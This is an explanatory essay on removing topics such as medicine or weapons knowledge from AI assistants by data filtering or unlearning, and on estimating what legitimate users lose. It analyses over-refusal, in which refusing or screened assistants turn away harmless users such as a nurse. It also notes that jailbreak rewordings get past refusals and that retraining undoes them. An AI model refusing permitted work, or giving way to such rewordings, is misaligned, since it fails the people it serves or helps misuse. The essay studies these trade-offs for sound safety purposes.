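# What Users Lose When a Topic Is Removed from an AI Assistant's Knowledge

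## What it means to remove a topic, and why a developer would consider it

Removing a topic means making the language model behind an AI assistant lack knowledge of a subject. The developer either leaves text about the subject out of the model's training data or tries to erase the knowledge after training. Interest has centred on subjects that could help someone build a weapon. For instance, Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it had filtered harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from the training data of a model it released for download that year. But removed knowledge is missing for every user, whatever their reason for asking.

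Medicine is a convenient example because almost everybody asks about it and researchers have built models without medical knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models on web text with the medical content removed. They chose medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. We can imagine three assistants. The untaught assistant is a model like theirs, which never learned medicine. The refusing assistant learned medicine and was also trained to decline dangerous requests. The screened assistant learned medicine too, but a separate program reads all its inputs and outputs and blocks what looks dangerous.

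Suppose someone asks the refusing, screened and untaught assistants whether dry lips are a sign of illness. The first two give the ordinary, reassuring answer. The untaught assistant's reply only resembles an answer. One of Rathi and Radford's models replied that dry lips can be a symptom of "cancer, heart disease, or other medical conditions", and another output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These were small models. A larger one would presumably write more smoothly, but it would have no more medical knowledge to draw on.

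Suppose someone asks how to poison a relative with prescription drugs so that no doctor would notice. The untaught assistant lacks the knowledge to answer, whether or not it recognises that the request is malicious. The refusing assistant declines to answer. With the screened assistant, the separate program blocks the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user.

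The untaught assistant fails the person with dry lips, and it does no better than the others against a poisoner who asks only once. It does better when the poisoner persists, claiming to be a toxicologist or rewording the question until one of the other assistants answers. Its disadvantage is greatest for a nurse whose patient has swallowed too many painkillers and who needs to know what dose is lethal. Because her words are close to the poisoner's, the refusing or the screened assistant may refuse or block her harmless request, an error known as over-refusal. But she can explain herself and ask again, and the developer can correct the rule later. Explaining herself to the untaught assistant doesn't help, because it never learned what she needs to know.

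### How a model comes to know a subject

A developer trains a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, and facts and skills accumulate in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings of answers. In Rathi and Radford's view, pretraining gives the model capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", while post-training brings them out in a form people can use. A developer who wants a model never to learn something must therefore change the pretraining data.

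Data filtering removes a topic by leaving text about it out of the data on which the model is first trained. That data can include hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so software sorts them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering out biology relevant to biological weapons and illustrates the procedure with three snippets. A sentence about Albert Camus contains no word on the blocklist, so it stays in. Advice to cover your cough to avoid spreading pathogens contains a listed word, so it goes to a classifier (a small model trained to sort text), which lets it through. A document that sets out the steps for creating a pathogen goes to the same classifier and is removed. Developers can choose how strict the filter is. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic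 gave each document a harmfulness score and could trade safety against usefulness by moving the cut-off.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge of a topic. Some methods in effect run training backwards on text about the topic, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. Others push the model's internal activity on such text towards random noise. Researchers use the word loosely. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) objects that it now commonly includes filters placed around an unaltered model, which arguably have nothing to do with unlearning.

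Refusal means declining to answer even when the model has the knowledge. A model learns to refuse in post-training, from examples of requests it should decline. The separate program in the screened assistant is a safeguard classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Neither measure removes knowledge from the model. A developer can also apply these measures to a model that lacks the knowledge. Rathi and Radford, for example, then trained their medically ignorant models to refuse medical questions.

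Retrieval means supplying a model with documents, for instance from a web search, while it answers. A model can use a passage it is given without having learned the contents beforehand, which makes it harder to say what the model "knows". O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this with the biology left out of their training. So an assistant that learned little about a topic in training may still be fairly well informed about it when it can search.

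A developer's reasons for removing a topic also depend largely on how people access the model. Users reach a hosted model only through the developer's service, where the developer can add classifiers, watch for abuse and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, change them and run the model without supervision.

### The case for ignorance

Refusal and classifiers have a poor record against determined people. Users have repeatedly found phrasings that get past them, known as jailbreaks, and when developers fix one gap, users find another. If the model lacks the knowledge, the developer no longer has to anticipate every such phrasing. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that carried out the filtering study with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argues that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely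 to help someone make one, even if it never refuses.

The argument is even stronger for open-weight models. A safeguard classifier is a separate program, so someone who runs the model at home can leave it out. Refusal is a trained habit that further training can undo, and EleutherAI notes that users sometimes undo it by accident while adapting a model. Ignorance is a property of the parameters themselves, so every copy of the model starts with it. This also matters if somebody steals a hosted model, since the thief gets the parameters without the service around them. A developer who intends to publish a model is therefore often choosing between ignorance and very little protection. A hosted model has other defences, so the developer has to consider whether ignorance adds enough to them to be worthwhile.

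Even here, "cannot" is slightly too strong. A person with enough text on the missing subject can teach it to the model. EleutherAI claims only that filtering resists this, and hopes that will be enough against people who have little data. A capable model may also work out part of what is missing. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that models may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge that remains. Retrieval can also supply the missing information. Removing a topic therefore makes misuse harder, by an amount that depends on the subject and on what other resources the user has.

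A developer might also remove a topic to change how the model itself behaves. Pretraining data contains a good deal of text about AI systems, including fiction and research on how they might go wrong, and some researchers think that training on text about misbehaving AI makes models misbehave. As future work, Chen and colleagues propose filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive or sabotage, along with documents that encourage such behaviour. The resulting models might be less capable of these behaviours and "less inclined to engage in them in the first place", but they report no test of the idea. There is some reason for caution, because O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which a model learns from a small subset of its documents, but less well for general tendencies such as toxicity, which do not depend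 on precise knowledge.

### Why unlearning is less thorough than filtering

Developers have to decide whether to filter out a topic before pretraining, and reversing that decision requires another training run. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes retraining from scratch as a trivial way to eliminate unwanted data, but one that is computationally infeasible in most cases. Unlearning is attractive mainly because it could produce a similar result with much less computation. Its goal has traditionally been a model that behaves just like one retrained without the data. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this retrained model generally does not exist for large language models, so researchers lack the obvious baseline.

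Removing a topic is hard because of how models store what they learn. Bogen and colleagues explain that a model's parameters are not directly interpretable, and that there is no clean way to find and delete one specific piece of information, as there is with a database record. According to *SoK* (2025), true removal often requires modifying every parameter, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model's other abilities, so many methods only keep the knowledge out of the answers. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that the usual methods mask a capability and leave the patterns behind it largely untouched. In one analysis they cite, a significant part of a popular technique's effect came from noise that disrupts the model's processing whenever the topic comes up, which is closer to a deep refusal than to forgetting.

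Unlearned knowledge usually takes less training to restore than to teach afresh, which suggests that unlearning doesn't fully remove it. In some experiments, even training on harmless, unrelated text restored it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on a small model trained on Wikipedia. After unlearning, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to regain its normal performance in the subject, while models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing document-level filtering took only 1.5 times as much text as reversing unlearning, while reversing the removal of individual medical tokens took 13 times as much. The evidence suggests that filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning, but how much harder depends on the filter.

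Filtering the training data also leaves some of a topic behind, because the topic appears in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from fragments quoted in English text. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator that was trained only on openly licensed pictures but can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse, because he appears in people's personal photographs.

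### Why the cost falls on people with good reasons to ask

A developer can train a model to discuss overdoses with someone treating a patient and to refuse when the aim is murder. The model will sometimes misjudge, but its judgement can be improved. If the knowledge has been removed, the model can't provide it to anyone, whatever their purpose. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, written about research with the company AE Studio, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. If a vetted biosecurity laboratory needs advanced virology and the general public is to go without it, the developer has to train two models, which would be prohibitively expensive at the size of the leading systems.

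Removing a topic matters for legitimate users because most of the subjects in question are dual-use, meaning that knowledge of them serves both legitimate work and harmful purposes. Virology helps researchers create vaccines but could also help someone design a deadly pathogen. Security teams need the details of a software flaw to fix it, and intruders need the same details to break in.

Removing a topic therefore does more harm when more people have good reasons to ask about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people ask an assistant medical questions in a week and a hundred of them mean harm. A refusing assistant that wrongly turns away one harmless question in a hundred fails about 10,000 people, while an assistant that was never taught medicine fails all 999,900 harmless users. To justify that, the hundred would have to be very dangerous, and the refusing assistant very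 bad at stopping them. The same technique may well be justified for the production details of a nerve agent, because perhaps only a few hundred chemists and weapons inspectors have a legitimate question about them, and many of those have better sources than a chatbot.

That comparison assumes that the developer can remove the nerve agent and nothing else, which is doubtful. Removing a topic may also remove adjacent knowledge, which is harmless knowledge close to that topic. Bogen and colleagues observe that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer who wanted to rule out that derivation would have to remove high-school chemistry, which they judge likely to be overbroad. They advise policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". The developer has to either leave some of X in the model or remove knowledge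 that people use for unrelated purposes, such as chemistry homework.

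## Estimating how much users would lose

Whether removing a topic is worth the loss to users depends on how often they ask about it and related topics, and on how much worse the answers become. A developer can use records of past questions to estimate how often users ask. Measuring how much worse the answers become requires an experiment, because nobody has yet used the model with the topic removed.

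### What people ask

The best public evidence is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed personal details, then a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context.

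By the end of that period, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, and information-seeking and writing about 24% each. Over the year, tutoring and teaching, which is part of practical guidance, made up 10.2% of all messages, how-to advice 8.5%, and computer programming only 4.2%. Even a tiny share is a lot of messages, because users were sending about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. A subject that comes up in one message in 10,000 would come up about 260,000 times a day.

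These categories mostly describe the kind of help a user wants, not the subject, which makes them hard to use when deciding whether to remove a topic. Under the classifier's instructions, a question about breakthroughs in cancer research counts as "specific info", while a question about shaping one's eyebrows counts as health. A student's request for an explanation of the immune system presumably counts as tutoring, and a nurse's request to correct a leaflet as editing. Tutoring and how-to advice account for about two-thirds of practical guidance, which leaves a little under 10% of all messages for creative ideas and the category of health, fitness, beauty and self-care combined. The health category can't be larger than that, but the share of messages about medicine could be larger or smaller.

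OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about healthcare. One in four of its 800 million or so regular users asks about healthcare in a given week, and more than 40 million people do so every day. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), which published the figures first, reports that OpenAI analysed anonymised conversations and surveyed users. OpenAI released the numbers alongside proposals for changing healthcare regulation, so it had some interest in showing that people rely on ChatGPT for health. Its definition of healthcare also includes insurance paperwork, which an assistant ignorant of medicine might still be able to help with. But insurance accounts for fewer than 2 million messages a week, out of what OpenAI says are billions, so excluding it would hardly change the 5%.

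Losing an answer matters more when users have fewer other places to get help. According to OpenAI, seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place before 8am or after 5pm, when most clinics are shut. OpenAI also reports that over four weeks in late 2025, people who live more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital sent about 580,000 health messages a week.

Anthropic's figures for its assistant, Claude, are quite different. The company publishes usage reports in which Claude answers set questions about anonymised transcripts. Since January, these have included whether each conversation succeeded and whether it was for work, education or personal use (Anthropic, 2026). The next report drew on a million conversations from one week in February 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Coding was still the top use at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's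 new data shows AI skill builds over time*, while the ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of traffic to 19% in three months. Coding work was also moving from the chat assistant to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model (Anthropic, *Economic Index March 2026 report*, 2026).

The 35% and ChatGPT's 4.2% come from different dates and different ways of counting, so the ratio between them is rough. Still, a developer who used ChatGPT's figures to predict what Claude's users would lose if Claude knew nothing about software vulnerabilities could be wrong by a factor of about eight, so developers need figures for their own product.

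Developers also need recent usage data, because a topic's share of conversations can grow while a model is in use. A developer who removed the topic when it was rare has no quick way to put it back. For example, OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) names health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks. OpenAI now updates its usage data regularly, with charts that run to the third quarter of 2026.

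### What the records leave out

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, deleted conversations, and anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in. They also covered only consumer accounts, which leaves out hospital or chemical company staff who use ChatGPT through their employer's business subscription. These exclusions probably matter more for sensitive topics than for recipes. Someone who has asked about an overdose seems more likely than average to delete the conversation, and a toxicologist is more likely to use an employer's account.

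Usage data also omit questions that people have stopped asking. If an assistant has refused or bungled questions about a subject for a year, its users will have learned to take them elsewhere, and the subject's share of usage will look misleadingly small. Chatterji and colleagues found that each group of users sent more messages over time, and attributed this partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering what the models could do. Presumably people also send fewer messages about a subject when a model gets worse at it. Demand is therefore best measured before any restriction, on a model that handles the subject well, because a low count afterwards is weak evidence that users don't mind the loss.

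Surveys can fill part of this gap. Anthropic launched one in April 2026, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) lists among the questions what people would want from AI in an ideal world. The answers can reveal demand that logs don't record, though they won't yield a precise share.

Classifier errors can also greatly inflate estimates for rare topics. If a topic's true share is 0.01%, about 110 of 1.1 million conversations would be about it, enough to estimate the share at roughly 0.008% to 0.012% if the classifier sorted every conversation correctly. But if it wrongly assigned just one in 1,000 of the other conversations to the topic, it would add about 1,100 false cases to the 110 real ones, and the topic would look eleven times as common as it is. Somebody therefore has to check the flagged conversations, which is difficult for a company that has promised that no person will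 read users' messages.

### From shares to an estimate

A simple formula combines these quantities:

**Loss = conversations × the sum of (share × fall × importance)**

The sum includes every kind of question that the removal affects, whether on the topic or adjacent to it. *Share* is the fraction of all conversations that contain that kind of question. *Fall* is the drop in the chance of a satisfactory answer. *Importance* is a weight, set at 1 for an ordinary question. If every weight is 1, the result is the number of good answers that users no longer get.

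Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations a day, and its developer is considering removing medicine or nerve-agent chemistry. The figures below are invented, although the share for medicine is close to OpenAI's figure for health.

| Questions affected | Share of conversations | Satisfactory before | Satisfactory after | Good answers lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5% | 85% | 10% | 37,500 |
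| Nerve-agent chemistry | 0.01% | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Adjacent to nerve agents, such as pesticides and chemistry homework | 1% | 85% | 83% | 200 |

For medicine, the estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.75 = 37,500 lost answers. The true figure would be higher because this leaves out adjacent subjects, such as nutrition and pet care. For nerve agents, the estimate is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.60 = 60 lost answers on the topic itself, plus 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 200 on adjacent subjects. More than three-quarters of these 260 answers would have gone to people who never asked about nerve agents.

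A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss small losses that fall on a few groups of users. Removing medicine lowers satisfaction across all conversations by 3.75 percentage points, which is hard to overlook, but removing nerve-agent chemistry lowers it by only 0.026 points. The developer could truthfully report no measurable change in the average even though people who handle pesticides or teach chemistry were getting slightly worse answers every day.

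Setting every weight to 1 counts a question about a stain remover the same as a question about a child who has just drunk some. If the on-topic questions about nerve agents came mainly from emergency doctors, the developer might give them a weight of 100. The 60 lost answers would then count as 6,000 and far outweigh the adjacent loss. No dataset supplies these weights. They should depend on what happens to a person who doesn't get a good answer, and on whether that person can get one elsewhere. Since reasonable people will choose different weights, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with several sets of weights and see whether the decision changes.

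The loss also varies within a topic, depending on the request. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that users ask for information or advice in about 49% of messages and ask ChatGPT to produce something in 40%. Two-thirds of the writing requests are for changes to text the user supplies, such as editing or translation. An assistant without medical knowledge could still correct the grammar of a discharge letter, but it wouldn't notice a wrong dose.

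The formula wrongly counts a misleading answer and "I don't know" as equally unsatisfactory. The person asking about dry lips would have been better off with no answer than with a vague mention of cancer. Where misleading answers are likely, the developer can score them below zero, so that they count as worse than no answer.

### Measuring the fall on conversations

To measure how much performance falls, a developer compares two models that differ only in whether they learned the topic. Filtering shrinks the dataset, so the filtered model might do worse just because it trained on less text. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on 550 billion tokens, repeating some documents for the filtered ones. In one version of the filter, they also replaced part of what they had removed with documents that contained blocklisted words but had passed the classifier, so that the amount of scientific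 text stayed about the same. Each training run took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is little computing power by the standards of a leading developer, which could therefore run a trial at this scale before committing to the full model, although a larger model's performance may not fall by the same amount.

The two models also need the same post-training and tools as the product, including web search if users will have it. O'Brien and colleagues did not formally train their models as assistants, because their tests consisted of single questions. Their finding that filtering did not visibly harm unrelated abilities is therefore not evidence of how an assistant would perform in conversation.

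The tester should sample by topic, with separate batches for the topic itself, for each adjacent subject, and for unrelated questions as a check, then weight each result by that batch's share of real traffic. The tester should choose the adjacent subjects in advance, because testing fifty subjects at the usual 5% significance level will produce two or three apparent changes by chance, on average.

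Real conversations are better than invented prompts, but they are hard to reuse. The user's second message was a response to the old model's first reply, so a tester can't replay the whole conversation with a new model. The tester can instead give both models the conversation up to a chosen message and grade only the next reply. Recruiting people to hold new conversations costs more, but it also shows whether they eventually get what they need. For a topic as rare as nerve agents, there may be too few conversations to sample, and the tester would have to ask chemists and weapons inspectors to write the questions they would actually ask.

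The graders should see the two replies side by side, in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. They mark each reply satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A refusal of a harmless request counts as unsatisfactory, so the same test can also measure over-refusal in a model that kept its knowledge.

Users' reactions are an unreliable guide to how good an answer was. Chatterji and colleagues had a model judge from each user's next message whether the user was satisfied, then compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. They measured agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.14 between the model and the majority human verdict, and only 0.20 among the humans themselves. When users had clicked the thumbs-down button, the model was about as likely to classify the exchange as good as bad. Even a perfect measure of satisfaction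 would miss the worst cases, because someone who asks about mixing two medicines and gets a fluent but wrong answer may well thank the assistant for it.

The annotators in that study never saw ChatGPT's replies. The replies tend to be very long, and Chatterji and colleagues note that judging them accurately can require an expert in the subject. An ordinary grader can judge recipes, but for drug doses or solvent handling, an untrained grader is likely to prefer whichever reply is better written, and only a pharmacist or a chemist will reliably spot the dangerous one. It makes sense to have two experts independently grade some of the same replies, so the developer knows how far to trust their verdicts.

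### How many conversations it takes

Experts are expensive, so the size of the test matters. Suppose the developer wants to detect the two-point fall in the adjacent questions, from 85% to 83%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number needed for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.83 × 0.17] ÷ (0.85 − 0.83)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the models were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the fall is real, the test will detect it four times in five. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.2686 ÷ 0.0004, or about 5,300 conversations per model. If an expert spends ten minutes on each reply (another invented figure), the 10,600 replies take nearly 1,800 hours.

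In the formula, the number of conversations needed is inversely proportional to the square of the fall in satisfaction, so small falls take far more conversations to detect. For the on-topic questions, where satisfaction drops from 80% to 20%, a few dozen conversations are plenty. To detect the 0.026-point fall in the overall average, starting from 85%, the developer would need about 30 million conversations per model, or a month of the imaginary assistant's traffic for each. The test is therefore practical only if the developer samples conversations by topic.

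Giving both models the same conversations can considerably reduce the number needed. The figure of 5,300 applies when each model gets a separate sample. When both answer the same questions, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and only the disagreements count towards the result. If the full model alone succeeded on 4% of questions and the ignorant model alone on 2%, about 1,200 shared conversations would be enough. A small pilot would give a fair idea of the rate of disagreement, which isn't known beforehand.

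A developer with a hosted model could also give the version without the topic to a random fraction of users for a few weeks. Unlike grading, this would detect users who give up on a subject or stop using the assistant. It would be hard to justify for medicine, since some of those users would be asking about real symptoms. It might be acceptable for a narrow topic if the related topics are harmless.

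### Why exam scores mislead

Multiple-choice exams cost almost nothing by comparison. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge with a widely used one, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Subject experts wrote its 1,273 questions to cover knowledge that is closely related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%.

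Someone who always chose the longest option would answer 46% of the questions correctly. For instance, the longest option is the correct one on a question about an influenza virus enzyme. O'Brien and colleagues then gave the options without the questions to three language models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, while three independent random guessers would all be right on about 20.

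To correct for this, O'Brien and colleagues built two other question sets. The first drops the 405 guessable questions, leaving 868. The second removes the options from the prompt and counts as the model's choice whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, after a correction for length. This set has 1,076 questions, because it excludes those that make no sense without the options, such as any with "both A and C" among the answers.

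The corrections make a large difference even for ordinary models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 72% on the full exam and 46% when the answer options were hidden. The table shows O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their "strong" filter discarded every document with two or more blocklisted words. The "weak" filter did the same, except that it used a classifier to keep some of those documents in the last stage of training.

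| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 guessable ones | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the full exam, the strongly filtered model appears to keep about three-quarters of the unfiltered model's score, but guessing alone would earn 25%. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model scores 18 points above guessing and the strongly filtered one about 10, so nearly half of the measurable knowledge is gone. When the answer options are hidden, the unfiltered model scores 36%, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering lowers the score to chance. The same filter therefore seems to have removed a quarter, nearly half, or all of the knowledge, depending on the exam. A developer who relied on the first figure would badly underestimate what users lose, because someone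 asking about a sick child doesn't give the model four answers to choose from.

The corrected sets have their own flaws. Filtering cut the score on the guessable questions by as much as 24 points, which suggests that guessing well from the options takes some knowledge of biology. Some of these 405 questions may just be easy, and leaving those out would discard evidence of real knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues did rule out the possibility that filtered models scored lower only because they were less used to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

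Exams of this size are also too small to detect the kind of loss seen in adjacent subjects. The weakly filtered model scored slightly lower than the strongly filtered one on the 868 questions, the opposite of what one would expect, but the difference was only seven questions. The margin of error on a single score is about three points either way, so a two-point fall could easily go undetected.

Even a large exam with no shortcuts would have the wrong questions for estimating what users lose. One WMDP question is about which mutations researchers observed when the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Hardly any users of a general assistant want to know that, but many want to know whether to get a flu jab. A model could fail the exam and still answer those users well, which is what a developer who filters out dangerous virology wants. The exam score is useful for checking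 that the dangerous knowledge is gone, but finding out whether the developer removed too much requires testing the model on questions like the one about flu jabs.

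## Useful knowledge that is lost along with the topic

Dangerous virology shares documents, sentences and facts with the knowledge needed to answer questions about flu jabs, so a filter that tries to separate them leaves in some dangerous text and removes some harmless text. Experiments have found only small losses outside the removed topic, but they used small models, and most of the tests were poor at detecting losses in closely related subjects.

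### Why a topic has no clean edge

Medical facts appear in documents about other subjects, as did the French phrases that GPT-2 learned. For example, a passage about growing vegetables without soil, which Rathi and Radford used to train their medical filter, mentions outbreaks of E. coli and salmonella from fresh vegetables. Their classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in their collection of educational web pages.

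Even a single song is hard to isolate. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched the kind of text that developers train on for the words of "Never Gonna Give You Up". The words appeared on lyrics pages, but also in a Python program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one collection, the matching passages came from at least 147 documents. A song can also contain words that are older than it is. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matches text that was online before the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A fact about virology is harder to isolate than a song, because people can explain it in many ways and there are no exact words to search for.

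Where a subject ends is partly a matter of definition. Rathi and Radford counted human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health, pregnancy or childcare. They based this boundary mostly on the subjects covered by three sets of medical exam questions. Under their definition, a question about postnatal depression is only partly about medicine.

A model can also work out facts that no remaining document contains. Suppose one web page gives the number of tablets a person can safely take in a day, and another gives the amount of the drug in each tablet. A model that can multiply can work out the daily limit in grams. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of the two pages, and patients need both. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which models even completed passages word for word after researchers had removed every exact match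 from the training data.

### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

Recall and precision measure how well a filter separates a topic from everything else. *Recall* is the share of on-topic documents that the filter removes, and *precision* is the share of removed documents that are on-topic. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 documents describe how to make a nerve agent, and a filter scores every document and removes those above a cut-off. The table shows invented results for three cut-offs.

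| Cut-off | Documents removed | On nerve agents | Harmless | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Middle | 50 | 18 | 32 | 90% | 36% |
| Low | 200 | 20 | 180 | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the cut-off from the middle value to the low one removes the last two nerve-agent documents and another 148 harmless ones. Those 148 score highly because they resemble the target, so many of them will be about pesticides, industrial chemistry or the history of chemical warfare. The wrongly removed documents therefore account for a large part of the related knowledge that users lose.

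Researchers often combine recall and precision into an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1, and the three cut-offs score 0.63, 0.51 and 0.18. A developer who maximised F1 would choose the high cut-off and miss half of the nerve-agent documents. F1 is useful for comparing filters, but it weights recall and precision equally, which may not suit a developer who would give up dozens of harmless documents to catch one dangerous one.

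Precision also depends on how rare the topic is. Suppose the developer uses the middle cut-off on 10,000 documents, of which 20 are still about nerve agents. The filter again catches 18 of them, but it now wrongly removes about 326 documents instead of 32, so precision falls from 36% to 5%. Documents about weapons are usually much rarer on the web than in the sets researchers use to test filters, so a filter can look more precise in testing than it will be in use.

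### What Anthropic's filter removed

Chen and colleagues tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared six ways of scoring documents. The method that needed the least computation counted how often names from a list of sensitive terms appeared. Another used a very simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. A third compared two language models, one of them specialised in harmful text. If the specialised model predicted a document much more easily than the ordinary one, the document probably contained similar material. The other three methods relied on a written description of the forbidden content. One trained a small language model on labelled examples, and two gave the description to the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as instructions.

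Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents for testing these methods, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of the model trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, the exam of weapons-related knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best classifier, with an F1 of 0.96, and the small trained model scored 0.94. Running the large model on all the pretraining data would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small one.

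Chen and colleagues also tested a two-step filter that used both models. It should have been more accurate, but the language model trained on its output did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real web documents were too different from the artificial ones. So a high F1 on artificial documents is weak evidence that a filter will remove the right things from real data.

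To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. They then compared each pair on WMDP and on five tests of harmless knowledge and skills. One of the five was MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and another used only its chemistry and biology questions. The other three covered maths, prose and code.

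Chen and colleagues counted only what a model scored above the 25% that guessing earns:

**Relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25)**

With the filter Chen and colleagues chose, accuracy on the dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filtered model kept 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing ((30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.67), which they report as a 33% reduction. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points. If that is a standard error, the reduction is uncertain by five or six percentage points either way.

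The relative score for prose and code is based on perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. The score is 2 minus the filtered model's perplexity divided by the unfiltered model's, so a filtered model with 5% higher perplexity scores 0.95.

The 33% reduction came from removing documents that scored above 0.939, and at that cut-off no test of harmless capabilities showed a significant drop. When Chen and colleagues trained models at other cut-offs, maths scores rose at some and fell at others, which looks like noise. Filters that removed too much mainly lowered chemistry and biology scores. Tightening a weapons filter is therefore likely to affect chemistry students and biology teachers first.

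The experiment shows that a developer can remove a third of a modest amount of dangerous knowledge with no detectable loss elsewhere. It provides much less evidence about what would be lost by removing most of that knowledge, because the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin.

### A broader filter and its effect on other knowledge

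O'Brien and colleagues removed much more from the training data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. To build the word list, they had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers related to biological threats. They kept 6,178 terms that appeared more often in those papers than in papers on general biology. The list includes "filoviruses", the family that contains Ebola, but also "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics".

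O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, which used only the word list, removed 8.42% of the pretraining data, or about 34.5 million of 410 million documents. They also tested a weak filter, which added the classifier in the last stage of training, and another filter that used the classifier in both stages.

On a test set of scientific papers, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were on target. When the researchers added web pages to the test, that share fell to 44%. More than a third of the documents in the larger test were on target, far more than anyone would expect on the web. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure precision on the real training data, but they think their filters have a high rate of false alarms.

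The classifier kept many of the documents that the word list flagged. In the last stage of training, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents, while the list and classifier together removed 4.96%. But O'Brien and colleagues set the classifier's cut-off so low that a document could be removed if it had only about a 1% chance, by the classifier's estimate, of being about the target topic. The filter removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Users probably lose nothing without these, since the web has plenty of other text about basketball, for example. The filter also removed a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics and a review of the role of infection in Crohn's disease, and there is less text to replace those.

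The first column of scores in the table covers the biological-threat questions with the answer options hidden. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The average also includes two common-sense tests, on which the models differed little.

| Filter | Threat questions | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
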